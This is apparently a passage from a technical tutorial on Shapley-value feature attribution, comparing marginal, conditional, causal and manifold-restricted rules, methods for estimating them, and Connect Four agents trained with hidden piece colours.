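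The example for the conditional rule is a biologist looking for genes that affect how patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, respond to a drug. The biologist uses the model only to learn about the disease. Chen and colleagues used real gene-expression measurements but simulated the drug response, so that they knew which genes affected it. They picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random and set the response to the sum of those genes' expression levels plus some noise.

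They then fitted a Lasso, a linear regression that tends to keep a few features from a correlated group and give the rest zero weight. The marginal rule gives zero to every gene that the Lasso drops, even one that truly affects the response. The conditional rule shares credit among correlated genes, and its ranking recovered more of the 40 genes at each position in the list.

Chen and colleagues also fitted an Elastic Net, a regression that spreads weight over correlated features, and ranked the genes by their marginal scores. This worked about as well as keeping the original model and switching to the conditional rule. It took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop. So the conditional rule may not be the most practical choice, even when the goal is to learn about the data.

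Watson (2022), in *Rational Shapley Values*, agrees that each rule answers a different question, but disagrees about what to use for scientific discovery. Conditional scores do not distinguish causes from correlates, so Watson recommends modelling interventions on the real-world features. Changing age would then affect income, and the hidden values would come from $p(X_{\bar S}\mid do(x_S))$ under a causal graph of the features. This differs from the marginal rule, although both are called "interventional".

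Watson compared the rules on a model of COMPAS, an algorithm that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The causal rule gave race more credit than the marginal rule did, because Watson assumed that race influences other features, such as the number of prior offences. The extra credit is only as reliable as that assumption, and analysts rarely know the full causal graph. In the leukaemia case, a laboratory choosing genes for further tests can tolerate some that are merely correlated with the response, but a claim that a gene causes the response needs causal evidence.

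In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues argue that Shapley values do not match what people expect from an explanation, and advise against using them except in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation. Chen and colleagues reply that having two rules is not a fatal flaw if each has a proper use. This answers the complaint about having to choose between them, but an applicant or a biologist may still misread a score computed with the right rule.

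### Keeping only the realistic splices

Taufiq and colleagues want to keep the causal reading of the marginal rule without relying on how a model behaves on inputs unlike those it was trained on. Their restricted rule averages only over points in $\mathcal Z$, so if two models differ by at most $\delta$ everywhere in $\mathcal Z$, their values of $v(S)$ also differ by at most $\delta$. The marginal rule has no such bound. Neither does the conditional rule if $\mathcal Z$ leaves out some of the data, because a large enough change to the output on those rare omitted points can shift the average by any amount.

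Many rules could offer this guarantee. Taufiq and colleagues prove that, among those that average the model's output over some distribution, theirs uses the distribution closest to the unrestricted one. They measure closeness by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event.

The drawback is that an unused feature can get credit again. Taufiq and colleagues prove that such a feature gets zero if $\mathcal Z$ is a box, meaning that the allowed values of one feature never depend on the others. The diagonal in the two-feature example is not a box, which is why $x_2$ gets 1/4 for a model that never uses it. Taufiq and colleagues defend this credit with an argument much like that of Frye and colleagues. A function that equals $f$ inside $\mathcal Z$ and zero outside it depends on $x_2$, and no evidence from inside $\mathcal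 Z$ can distinguish it from $f$.

Yeh, Lee and colleagues offer a different compromise, Joint Baseline Shapley, in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022). It fills in hidden features from a baseline input $x'$ and multiplies the output by the probability density of the result:

$$v(S)=f(x_S,x'_{\bar S})\,p(x_S,x'_{\bar S}).$$

Unlikely inputs then count for little, but the scores explain the product $f\cdot p$, which can behave quite differently from $f$. Taufiq and colleagues give an example with two independent standard normal features and the model $f(x)=\exp(x_1^2/2)$. The density is proportional to $\exp(-x_1^2/2-x_2^2/2)$, so $x_1$ cancels out of the product. A version of the method that averages over baselines therefore gives zero to $x_1$, the only feature the model uses. The product rule clearly fails here, though the example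 is extreme because this $f$ has an infinite average and hence no marginal Shapley values to compare with.

To compare the rules, Taufiq and colleagues generated two features with a correlation of 0.85 and explained a model that returns $x_1$. They computed scores for 500 points and counted how often $x_2$, which the model doesn't use, ranked first. It never ranked first with interventions and no restriction, and the marginal rule must give the same result because it satisfies Dummy. The restricted rule ranked $x_2$ first for 4% of the points, the averaged version of Joint Baseline Shapley for about 20%, and the conditional rule for more than 30%.

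The conditional figure follows from the rule's definition. The conditional scores here are $\phi_1=x_1-0.425x_2$ and $\phi_2=0.425x_2$, so $x_2$ ranks first whenever $x_1$ lies between 0 and $0.85x_2$. For normally distributed features, this happens about 32% of the time. Taufiq and colleagues count these cases as errors because they take the causal effect of each input as the truth, but someone who wants to measure the information each input carries would not count them as errors.

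They then added $5x_2$ to the model's output, but only outside a region holding 99.9% of the data. The unrestricted interventional rule then ranked $x_2$ first for more than half of the points. The restricted rule did so for only about 10%, the lowest share of any method compared. Restricting exactly to the region would have left the restricted rule's scores unchanged, so the rise from 4% before the change presumably comes from errors in deciding which splices to keep.

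The same weakness lets a developer hide a biased model. Taufiq and colleagues built classifiers that relied only on race for real inputs but on two made-up columns for inputs outside the estimated manifold. They used COMPAS data on 6,172 defendants and a dataset on crime in US communities, where the sensitive feature was the white share of the population. The marginal rule, the conditional rule and the averaged Joint Baseline rule all ranked a made-up column first more often than race. The restricted rule ranked race first for most of the 500 test points and never a made-up column.

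The design favours the restricted rule in two ways. Taufiq and colleagues deliberately correlated the made-up columns with race, which leads the conditional rule to give those columns credit. They also used the estimated region $\mathcal Z$ both to decide where the classifier would switch columns and to compute the explanation. An auditor would have to estimate the region without knowing where a developer had tampered with the model. The guarantee also does not cover changes inside the region.

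*RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) uses exact constraints when a database supplies them, instead of estimating a region. In its loan example, each age belongs to one life stage, so an applicant aged 35 is always "middle". RelShap fills in the life stage that the age requires, and otherwise draws hidden values as the marginal rule does.

They tested it on a model with only these two features. For valid inputs, the model's output depended on whether the applicant was over 50, and for impossible ones it also included a term based on life stage. Impossible inputs arose in 31.8% of coalitions under Kernel SHAP (a standard marginal method), 5.1% under ManifoldShap, 4.8% under an estimated conditional rule and none under RelShap. Only RelShap gave age the larger score no matter how large the extra term became.

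An exact conditional rule would never have produced an impossible pair either, so the 4.8% comes from estimation error. RelShap prevents only violations of the constraints it uses, so it can still produce a splice that is possible but very unlikely. Lee and colleagues also warn that a false constraint inferred from too little data would distort the scores.

### Matching the rule to the question

People do not necessarily find realistic explanations clearer. The audit in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* compared eight kinds of Shapley values over 3,735 case reviews by 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts. The variant they rated clearest departs from the data even more than the marginal rule does, because it draws each hidden feature separately and so also breaks the dependencies among the hidden features. Its odds of a "clear" rating were 1.52 times the average.

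Conditional explanations raised the odds of greater confidence by a factor of 1.58 compared with no explanation, but none of the eight kinds tested made decisions more accurate. These results are a reason not to choose a rule by how clear or convincing its explanations seem. The researchers left out ManifoldShap because they judged such methods impractical for systems that must respond within milliseconds.

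Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution depends on such assumptions, and that for Shapley values the definition of $v$ is often the one that matters most. They propose a ten-item checklist to help studies report these choices with the scores. The table below draws on recommendations from Chen and colleagues, Watson, and Taufiq and colleagues.

| Question | Rule | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
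| Which inputs does this model respond to, even in unrealistic combinations? | Marginal | Untrained behaviour can dominate the scores |
| Which inputs does it respond to in realistic combinations? | Restricted | Scores depend on the chosen region, and unused features may get credit |
| What information do its predictions reflect, including through substitutes? | Conditional | Correlated features get credit even if the model never reads them |
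| What would happen if someone changed this feature in the real world? | Interventional, with a causal graph | The causal graph may be wrong |

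## Estimating on-manifold attributions for a model that is already trained

The conditional rule averages a model's output over data points that have the same values for the shown features, but most datasets contain few such points or none. An auditor who can run the model but not retrain it therefore has to estimate the average. Estimating it is easy for a few yes-or-no features and harder with more features or continuous values.

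### Matching rows

When there are only a few discrete features, the hidden values can be taken directly from the data. Frye and colleagues did this for the ten yes-or-no answers in the LSD survey. For each coalition, they picked a random person whose answers matched the shown ones and ran the random forest on that person's full record, so every input was a real record. They repeated this a million times.

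Exact matching fails on continuous data. Suppose no two abalone share the exact value of any measurement. Once any one measurement is shown, an animal in the dataset matches only itself, and a new animal has no match. For the animal in the dataset, the first measurement shown moves the output from the average to $f(x)$, and further measurements add nothing. Each of the eight measurements comes first in an eighth of the orders, so all eight get the same score, regardless of the model.

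One remedy is to accept near matches. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) takes hidden values from the $k$ training points closest to the input on the shown features. *shapr* (Jullum, Olsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a version by Aas and colleagues that gives closer points more weight and typically keeps the nearest ones until they hold 95% of the total weight. But the model still receives the shown values of one data point and the hidden values of another. When the neighbours are not very close, the result is an ordinary splice. *MotionBench-XAI* (2026), a benchmark of Shapley explanations for data that vary over space and time, classes the weighted version as off-manifold.

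Aas and colleagues also proposed assuming a shape for the distribution. If the features are jointly normal with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the hidden features given the shown ones are normal too, with mean

$$\mu_{\bar S}+\Sigma_{\bar S S}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}(x_S-\mu_S).$$

An analyst who assumes that the features are jointly normal needs only their means and covariances. A Gaussian copula is less strict, because it keeps each feature's own distribution and assumes normality only for the dependence between features. Both methods can fail on clustered data. In the outlier experiment, every feature lay near 0 or 1, but values filled in from a normal distribution would often be near 1/2.

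### Generating the hidden features

Frye and colleagues developed a more general method, which trains neural networks to generate hidden values that fit the shown ones. It extends the variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress data points into short codes and reconstruct them. The code $z$ stands in for the few unobserved causes behind the data. It had two numbers for the abalone and sixteen for the handwritten digits. The method uses three networks:

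- The encoder $q(z\mid x)$ reads a complete data point and gives a distribution over codes.
- The decoder $p(x\mid z)$ turns a code back into feature values.
- The masked encoder $r(z\mid x_S)$ reads only the shown features and gives a distribution over codes.

In each training step, we take a real data point and hide some of its features by overwriting them with −1, a value that never occurs in the data. The encoder reads the complete point and the masked encoder reads the partial one. We then draw a code from the encoder's distribution, decode it, and adjust all three networks to increase

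$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\bigl[\log p(x\mid z)\bigr]-\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,r(z\mid x_S)\bigr)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\bigr),$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $p(z)$ is a standard normal distribution and $\beta$ is a tuning constant. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The middle term trains the masked encoder to predict, from part of the input, the codes that the encoder finds with all of it. The last term keeps the codes smoothly arranged.

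The first two terms have a direct justification. Together, the masked encoder and decoder give $x$ the probability $\int p(x\mid z)\,r(z\mid x_S)\,dz$. Multiplying and dividing by $q$ and applying Jensen's inequality gives

$$\log\int p(x\mid z)\,r(z\mid x_S)\,dz\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{q}\bigl[\log p(x\mid z)\bigr]-\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,r(z\mid x_S)\bigr).$$

Training therefore raises a lower bound on the log probability of the real data point given its shown features.

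To estimate $v(S)$ for a new input, we give the shown features to the masked encoder, draw a code, decode it to fill in the hidden features, and run the original model on the result. We repeat this and average the model's outputs. If the few visible pixels fit both a 3 and an 8, the draws should include both.

The same three networks work for every coalition, whereas a method based on decision trees has to fit a new tree for almost all of the $2^n$ coalitions. The generative model is also trained without using the model under study, so many researchers with different predictive models could use one good generative model of a popular dataset, as *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) points out.

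The completed inputs can still leave the manifold. Once the code is fixed, the decoder draws each feature independently, so it loses any dependence between features that the code does not capture. *MotionBench-XAI* describes current generators as close to the manifold but imperfect.

We can test the generator by hiding the same features in each of many real data points and having it fill them in. If the filled-in values follow the true conditional distribution, the completed points have the same distribution as real data, and the model's outputs on them have the same distribution as its outputs on real data. In the outlier experiment, Frye and colleagues found that the outputs matched in this way when they sampled from the known conditional distribution, but not when they used splices. A mismatch shows that the generator is faulty, but a match is weaker evidence that it works, because a model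 can give ordinary outputs for strange inputs.

### Predicting the output directly

Shapley values require only $v(S)$, so an analyst doesn't have to fill in the hidden values. Frye and colleagues' other method trains a surrogate model $g$ to predict the output of the original model $f$ from a partial input. At each step, we run $f$ on a real data point, hide some of the point's features, and adjust $g$ to reduce $(f(x)-g(x_S))^2$, so $f$ never processes an artificial input.

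The same partial input can come with many different targets, since $f$ also depends on the hidden features. Squared error makes $g$ settle on their average. Write $v(x_S)=\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S]$ for the conditional value. For any fixed coalition,

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(X)-g(X_S))^2\bigr]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(X)-v(X_S))^2\bigr]+\mathbb{E}\bigl[(v(X_S)-g(X_S))^2\bigr].$$

Expanding the square also produces the cross term $2\,\mathbb{E}[(f(X)-v(X_S))(v(X_S)-g(X_S))]$. This term is zero because, among data points with the same shown values, the second factor is constant and the first averages to zero. Since $g$ appears only in the last term of the equation, the error is smallest when $g=v$.

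For the model $f=x_1$ on the two-point data, where $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ are equally common, a surrogate given only $x_2=1$ always has a target of 1, so it learns to output 1. When it is given neither feature, its target is 0 or 1 equally often, and the output that minimizes squared error is 1/2. These outputs are the conditional values from the previous section. With absolute error, any output between 0 and 1 would be equally good in the second case.

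The derivation applies to each coalition separately, so a perfect surrogate would equal $v$ however often each coalition came up in training, as long as none was left out. Real surrogates are imperfect and are most accurate on the coalitions they are trained on most often. Frye and colleagues therefore draw coalitions with the weights from the Shapley formula. One way to do this is to shuffle the features, pick one at random and take the features before it as the coalition.

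Hiding each feature on a coin flip would be a poor substitute. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, and coin flips would almost always show between 350 and 434 of them, while the Shapley formula gives every coalition size from 0 to 783 the same total weight. The surrogate would then be outside its training distribution for the coalitions that carry most of the weight. *FastSHAP* (2021), which trains another network to output Shapley values directly, also concentrates its surrogate's training on the coalitions likely to be needed for that network.

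The input to a surrogate also has to indicate which features are hidden. Frye and colleagues mark them with −1. Jullum and colleagues describe another version, which doubles the length of the input and uses the second half to record which features are shown. The alternative is to fit a separate regression for each coalition, but 20 features would require over a million regressions, which would share no information.

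*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tried both versions with TabPFN, a network pretrained on synthetic tables. TabPFN was competitive when fitted separately to each coalition but did worse as a single surrogate. This is probably because its synthetic tables contained too few examples with whole columns missing, so the explanation method itself had to work on unfamiliar inputs.

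### How accurate are the estimates?

Frye and colleagues score an estimate $\hat v$ with the same squared error that trains the surrogate:

$$\mathrm{MSE}=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\bigl(f_y(x)-\hat v_y(S)\bigr)^2,$$

where $f_y(x)$ is the model's probability for class $y$, the class is random, and $S$ follows the Shapley weights. Anyone can calculate this on real data without knowing the true $v$. On their four datasets, the test errors were:

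| Data | Splicing | Generative model | Surrogate | Row matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug survey | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 | 0.0436 |
| Abalone | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 | – |
| Census | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 | – |
| MNIST digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 | – |

No method can reach zero error, because the shown features don't fully determine the model's output on the complete input. By the equation above, each error is an unavoidable part plus the mean squared distance from the true $v$. For the drug survey, the row-matching estimate of the unavoidable part is 0.0436. Subtracting it from each error leaves 0.0198 for splicing, 0.0100 for the generative model and 0.0005 for the surrogate. The square roots give typical errors in $v$ of about 14, 10 and 2 percentage points.

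For the other datasets, the unavoidable part of the error is unknown. The surrogate's error on the digits is less than half the generative model's, but this does not show how close either is to the true $v$.

The surrogate's error also varied less across ten training runs, with a standard deviation of at most 0.0002, compared with 0.0005 to 0.0009 for the generative model. The surrogate needed roughly a tenth as many model evaluations for the same precision, because it returns $v(S)$ in one step while the generative method averages over samples.

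The comparison somewhat favours the surrogate, which trains on the same quantity used to score it. Sampling noise also increases the generative method's error. If the method averages $B$ draws, the noise adds the variance of a single draw divided by $B$, even when the generator is perfect.

*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) later found that two generative methods generally beat both single surrogates and separate regressions in simulations with moderately dependent features. It also found that regression methods are often slower to train than sampling methods but far faster at explaining predictions, which they do almost instantly. An analyst therefore has more reason to choose a surrogate when there are thousands of predictions to explain than when there are ten.

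Jullum and colleagues warn that the squared error measures the accuracy of $v$, not of the Shapley values, and that errors for different coalitions may cancel in the Shapley formula. In simulations, however, the errors in $v$ and in the Shapley values rose roughly in proportion, so they consider the squared error a decent way to rank methods.

A surrogate with a good average score can still misrepresent the model for some inputs or coalitions. Two coalitions are easy to check. With every feature shown, $g$ should return $f(x)$, and with none shown, it should return the model's average output. Shapley values computed from $g$ alone add up to the difference between these two outputs, so errors in either output distort the total. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) measures the mean squared difference between a surrogate and its target over a stated set of inputs, which can differ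 from the inputs used to fit the surrogate. An auditor could apply this measure to the complete records of a small group of people, because the surrogate's errors on such a group barely affect the overall average.

Taufiq and colleagues object that training a surrogate is even harder than training the original model, because the surrogate has to predict well from every coalition. Each new model also needs its own surrogate.

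### Weighting splices by how realistic they are

Taufiq and colleagues' restricted rule, ManifoldShap, needs no model of the hidden features. It needs only a classifier $c$ that returns 1 for inputs inside the chosen region and 0 for inputs outside it. We make $m$ splices $s_1,\dots,s_m$ as the marginal rule does, run both the model and the classifier on each, and calculate

$$\hat v(S)=\frac{\frac1m\sum_j f(s_j)\,c(s_j)}{\frac1m\sum_j c(s_j)}.$$

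The numerator is the model's average output over all splices, with the output for unrealistic splices set to zero. Dividing by the share of realistic splices corrects for those zeros.

A small error in the classifier matters when the model's output beyond the boundary is extreme, as with the model $h$ from the earlier examples. With only $x_1=1$ shown, half the splices are $(1,0)$, where $h$ returns 11, and half are $(1,1)$, where it returns 1. A correct classifier gives $(1,0)$ a score of 0, so the estimate is 1. If the score is 0.1 instead, the estimate becomes $(1.1+1)/(0.1+1)\approx1.9$.

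This takes no more runs of $f$ than the marginal rule with the same number of splices. But if only one splice in a thousand is realistic, a thousand splices leave about one to average. This problem would usually arise with images.

One way to build the classifier is to alter random features of real data points and train a network to tell the altered points from the originals. But some altered points will still be realistic, so their labels are unreliable. Another way is to estimate the probability density and accept inputs whose density is above a threshold $\epsilon$. Since typical densities vary greatly between datasets, Taufiq and colleagues set the threshold so that a chosen share of held-out data passes.

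Kernel density estimation spreads a little probability around every training point. Its mean squared error shrinks as $N^{-4/(4+n)}$ with $N$ data points and $n$ features, so halving the error takes about 2.8 times as much data with two features, but more than 11,000 times with fifty. For many features, Taufiq and colleagues suggest a variational autoencoder instead. The autoencoder gives a lower bound on the density, so if it models the data accurately, the estimated region lies inside the true one.

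As the threshold $\epsilon$ approaches zero, the scores approach the unrestricted interventional ones. A high threshold protects more against untrained behaviour, but it discards realistic inputs and gives more credit to features the model does not use.

Taufiq and colleagues showed this with data in which $x_2$ closely follows the sine of $x_1$, and a model that returns $x_1$. With a threshold of zero, $x_2$ correctly scored zero. When the region held 90% or 85% of the data, the scores for $x_2$ spread out but stayed closer to zero than the conditional scores did. At 80%, they no longer clustered around zero.

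Lee and colleagues caution that ManifoldShap's explanations may depend on the quality of the classifier. In one test by Taufiq and colleagues, however, the accuracy of the density estimate barely changed the results. They trained an autoencoder on 50 strongly correlated features for 10, 50 and 200 passes over the data, and the squared error of its density estimate fell from 395 to 64. ManifoldShap ranked the right feature first for between 78.5% and 80.2% of the points with these estimates, and for 81% with the exact density. ManifoldShap uses the density only to check which side of a threshold each point falls on, so a crude estimate is enough if it puts most points on the correct side.

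If the boundary is badly drawn, the classifier may reject more held-out real data than the threshold allows, or the scores may change sharply when the threshold changes slightly.

In *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021), Qiu, Yang and colleagues apply a similar weighting to LIME, RISE and Occlusion, three methods that hide parts of images. They multiply the classifier's probability for each altered image by an inlier score between 0 and 1. The score depends on how closely the image's features, taken from a late layer of a neural network, resemble those of the nearest class. It is 0 for a completely grey image and 1 for the original. They prefer this to a strict cut-off, which treats every image above the threshold alike, and to filling in the hidden parts with a generator, which may still produce unrealistic images.

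The product has a drawback that ManifoldShap's ratio avoids. An unrealistic image with a class probability of 0.9 and an inlier score of 0.1 counts as 0.09, the same as a fully realistic image with a class probability of 0.09. The method therefore treats a lack of information as evidence against the class. Joint Baseline Shapley has a similar flaw.

### Software, computing limits and confidence intervals

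Most Shapley software calculates only marginal values. The main exception is Jullum and colleagues' shapr, an R package with a Python version. It implements near matching, normal distributions and copulas, trees, an autoencoder, and both kinds of regression. Users supply a model, training data and the predictions to explain, then choose a method. They can also choose a different method for each coalition size, such as a normal distribution when few features are hidden and something more flexible when many are.

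The package reports each method's squared error, which makes the methods easy to compare. In one example, Jullum and colleagues explained 146 daily forecasts of bicycle rentals with seven features, using 40 of the 128 coalitions. The tree method clearly beat splicing and took about ten seconds. Its squared error was about 1.17 million, so the estimates typically differed from the full forecasts by about 1,080 rentals a day, though it is unknown how much of that difference is unavoidable.

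Estimation is necessary partly because exact calculation can take too long. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) shows this for decision trees and linear regressions when the distribution is a finite dataset. Marginal Shapley values can then be computed in polynomial time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Conditional ones are NP-hard, so a fast exact algorithm for them would also solve a large class of problems for which no one has found a fast algorithm in decades of trying. For neural networks, both kinds are hard to compute, even when the features are independent.

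These results concern exact answers in the worst case. Matching rows for a single coalition is quick, and averaging over randomly chosen feature orders approximates the exact answer. The larger obstacle for most users is not knowing the conditional distribution.

Estimates also need error bars, but existing packages provided none with guarantees for conditional importance. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) provides them for a global measure based on $\mathbb{E}[(f(X)-v(X_S))^2]$, the unavoidable error in predicting $f(X)$ from $X_S$. A feature's importance is the average amount by which revealing it reduces this error.

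Sampling noise would bias the squared error upwards, as it does for the generative method. Gnasso therefore splits the samples into two independent halves, calculates $\hat v$ from each, and multiplies their differences from $f(x)$ instead of squaring a single difference. Because the halves are independent, their noise cancels on average.

In simulations with 500 data points and independent features, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true importance 91% to 96% of the time. When two features had a correlation of 0.9, this coverage fell to 73% for one and 68% for the other, and adding data did not raise it. Coverage also fell, to 80% and 88%, when Gnasso fitted a Gaussian copula to two features with a different kind of dependence. So the intervals are least reliable for strongly dependent features, where the choice between marginal and conditional values matters most. For correlations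 of about 0.9 or more, Gnasso recommends giving the correlated features one joint score, or estimating the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data.

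## Training an agent on every level of hidden features

A developer who controls the training can train the network on inputs with some features hidden. These partial inputs then become part of the training distribution. The network learns to give an output for each coalition, so the developer does not have to estimate $v$ afterwards. Wäldchen and colleagues trained Connect Four agents this way, hiding the colours of randomly chosen pieces, and measured how much the training weakened their play.

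### Hiding colours but not pieces

Hidden-feature training only works if the network can't infer the hidden features from the visible ones. A network could often work out a randomly hidden pixel in a photograph from its neighbours, but the colour of a Connect Four piece is much harder to infer from the pieces around it. Wäldchen and colleagues also wanted a small, discrete input and a game complex enough to justify using a neural network.

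The colours are not completely independent, though, because players alternate. A board with 20 pieces has ten of each colour, so an agent could work out a single hidden colour by counting the others. Counting is much less useful when the colours of seven pieces are hidden. If the 13 visible pieces are seven red and six blue, the hidden ones must be three red and four blue, which leaves 35 possible arrangements. The rules may exclude a few of these, such as any that already contain a finished line of four.

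Wäldchen and colleagues hide only the colour of a piece and leave its position visible. A move in Connect Four is legal if the column still has a free field, so the agent can tell which moves are legal. If positions were hidden too, the agent might try to play in a full column, and its results would reflect illegal moves as well as bad strategy. The same approach suits Go and Hex, but not chess or checkers, where the legal moves depend on the colour and type of the pieces.

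Even when every position is visible, the network has to learn which moves are legal. In later games between copies of one of these agents, Wäldchen and colleagues recorded illegal-move rates of 0% to 6%, depending on the pairing. They suggest using a model of the rules to filter out illegal moves, which could also extend the method to other games.

### The encoding and the hiding rule

The network receives the board as three grids of zeros and ones, each with six rows and seven columns. The first grid marks the first player's red pieces, the second marks the other player's blue pieces, and the third marks the open fields. We hide a piece's colour by setting its entry in the first two grids to zero.

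| Field | Red grid | Blue grid | Open grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red piece | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue piece | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Empty | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Piece with hidden colour | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On a fully visible board, the third grid is redundant because a field is open exactly when it is neither red nor blue. When some colours are hidden, the grid distinguishes a hidden piece from an empty field. Some surrogates take extra inputs that mark which features are shown, and these serve the same purpose, as *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* explains.

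During training, the hiding works as follows on every turn:

1. Draw a number $p$ uniformly between 0 and a fixed maximum $p_{\max}$.
2. Count the pieces on the board, $t$, and calculate $\lfloor pt\rfloor$, which is $pt$ rounded down.
3. Choose that many pieces at random, with every selection equally likely, and hide their colours.

Suppose the board has $t=20$ pieces and the draw is $p=0.35$. Then $pt=7$, so the agent gets the colours of 13 pieces and only the positions of the other seven. There are 77,520 ways to choose the seven. Any other $p$ of at least 0.35 but below 0.40 would also hide seven colours.

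The rule makes a new draw on the next turn and may reveal colours it has just hidden. The network has no memory, so it has to choose each move from the current partial board alone.

Wäldchen and colleagues trained three agents that differ only in the maximum:

- FI (full information) always gets every colour.
- PI-50 (partial information) trains with $p_{\max}=0.5$.
- PI-100 trains with $p_{\max}=1$.

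### The network and its training

The strongest Connect Four programs trained by reinforcement learning combine a network with a search through possible future moves. Wäldchen and colleagues wanted to explain the network's decision alone, so they used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which can train a network to play well without search. They started from a design in João Crespo's 2019 master's thesis and added two layers.

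The board first passes through four convolutional layers, which apply the same filters at every position. Each layer has 512 channels and $3\times3$ filters with a stride of 1. The first two pad the edges with zeros to keep the board's $6\times7$ shape, and the other two shrink it to $4\times5$ and then $2\times3$. The resulting 3,072 numbers pass through five fully connected layers, the first with 1,024 outputs and the others with 512 each. All nine layers use ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero.

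The network then splits into two heads. The policy head uses a softmax to give a probability for each of the seven columns. The value head uses a tanh, which keeps its estimate of the reward between −1 and 1.

During self-play, the agent stores the board, both outputs and the reward for every turn. An illegal move ends the game and earns −2, one less than a loss. Only that last turn of the game then goes into the training data. Rewards pass back to earlier turns with a discount factor of 0.75 per step, so a win five steps later counts as about 0.24.

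PPO raises the probability of moves that led to more reward than the value head predicted, and lowers it for moves that led to less. It also limits each update. With the clipping parameter at 0.2, raising a move's probability above 1.2 times its old value, or lowering it below 0.8 times that value, doesn't improve the training objective any further.

The total loss weights the policy term by 1, the value head's error by 0.5, and an entropy term by 0.01. The entropy term favours policies that spread probability over several columns. After every ten games, the Adam optimiser takes four steps with a learning rate of 0.0001. Wäldchen and colleagues do not give the number of training games, so anyone repeating the experiment would have to choose a stopping point, perhaps when the win rate against a fixed opponent stops rising.

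### Why the agent has to practise at every level

The Shapley formula gives every coalition size the same total weight, so an agent used to calculate Shapley values should be trained on boards ranging from nearly full to nearly blank. Drawing $p$ uniformly provides this range.

A theorem by the game theorist Guillermo Owen explains the connection. As *A Multilinear Sampling Algorithm to Estimate Shapley Values* (2020) presents it, we form a random coalition by including each feature other than $i$ independently with probability $q$. The Shapley value of $i$ is its expected marginal contribution to this coalition, averaged over all $q$ from 0 to 1.

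To see why, take a particular coalition $S$ of the other $n-1$ features. For a given $q$, it comes up with probability $q^{|S|}(1-q)^{n-1-|S|}$, the factor that also appears in *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Averaging over $q$ gives

$$\int_0^1 q^{|S|}(1-q)^{n-1-|S|}\,dq=\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!},$$

which is exactly the weight of $S$ in the Shapley formula.

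Tossing a fair coin to decide whether to hide each piece's colour is the same as fixing $q$ at 1/2, which would work as badly for the agent as for the surrogate for handwritten digits. On a board with 40 pieces, it would hide about 20 colours, with a standard deviation of about 3. Only about one board in 450 would have ten or fewer colours hidden, or 30 or more, and only about one in a trillion would have all 40 hidden. Yet coalitions with at most ten or at least 30 of the colours visible carry more than half of the Shapley weight.

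Fair coins are nonetheless common. *Using Shapley Values and Variational Autoencoders to Explain Predictive Models* (2021) uses them by default to train a generator of hidden values. Every coalition then has some chance of appearing, so the generator can in principle handle any of them. The paper also offers the option of hiding each set of features as often as the Shapley calculation will use it, much as Frye and colleagues do for their surrogate.

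The Connect Four rule fixes the number of hidden colours instead of tossing a coin for each piece, but the match is nearly as good. For PI-100, the number hidden in training, $\lfloor pt\rfloor$, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to $t-1$. In the Shapley calculation, over all pieces and orders, the number is equally likely to be anything from 1 to $t$ before a piece's colour is revealed, and from 0 to $t-1$ afterwards. The boards after the reveal therefore have exactly the training distribution of hidden colours.

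Of the boards used to compute the scores, only the one with every colour hidden, which gives $v(\emptyset)$, is outside the training distribution. As printed, the training rule never produces this board, because $\lfloor pt\rfloor$ equals $t$ only if $p$ is exactly 1, which has probability zero. The effect on the scores is limited, because $v(\emptyset)$ enters every piece's score with the same weight, $-1/t$. On a board with 20 pieces, an error of 0.2 in $v(\emptyset)$ would shift every score by 0.01, which changes their total but not their ranking.

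PI-50 has a similar gap at its upper limit. Because $p$ is below 0.5, the rule never hides exactly half the colours when the number of pieces is even. With 20 pieces, the agent trains with at most nine colours hidden, but the later tournament between explanation methods hides ten. This difference probably matters little.

Both gaps may come from the notation. Wäldchen and colleagues use $t$ for the turn number when they describe training, but for the number of pieces when they define coalitions. If $t$ counts the move about to be played, the board has only $t-1$ pieces and the rule can hide all of them. Someone repeating the experiment could avoid the ambiguity by hiding $\lfloor p(t+1)\rfloor$ of the $t$ pieces. With $p_{\max}=1$, every number of hidden pieces from 0 to $t$ would then be equally likely.

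### What the training costs in playing strength

Wäldchen and colleagues tested the agents against Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which chooses a move by simulating many games from the current position and plays better with more simulations. Each agent always played its most probable move, and each win rate covers 1,000 games. In a second test, two perfect solvers played a 41-move game against each other, and the researchers counted how often each agent gave the solver's move the highest probability.

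| Test | Crespo's agent | FI | PI-50 | PI-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, 500 simulations | 0.92 | 0.972 | 0.793 | 0.684 |
| Win rate, 1,000 simulations | 0.896 | 0.936 | 0.66 | 0.469 |
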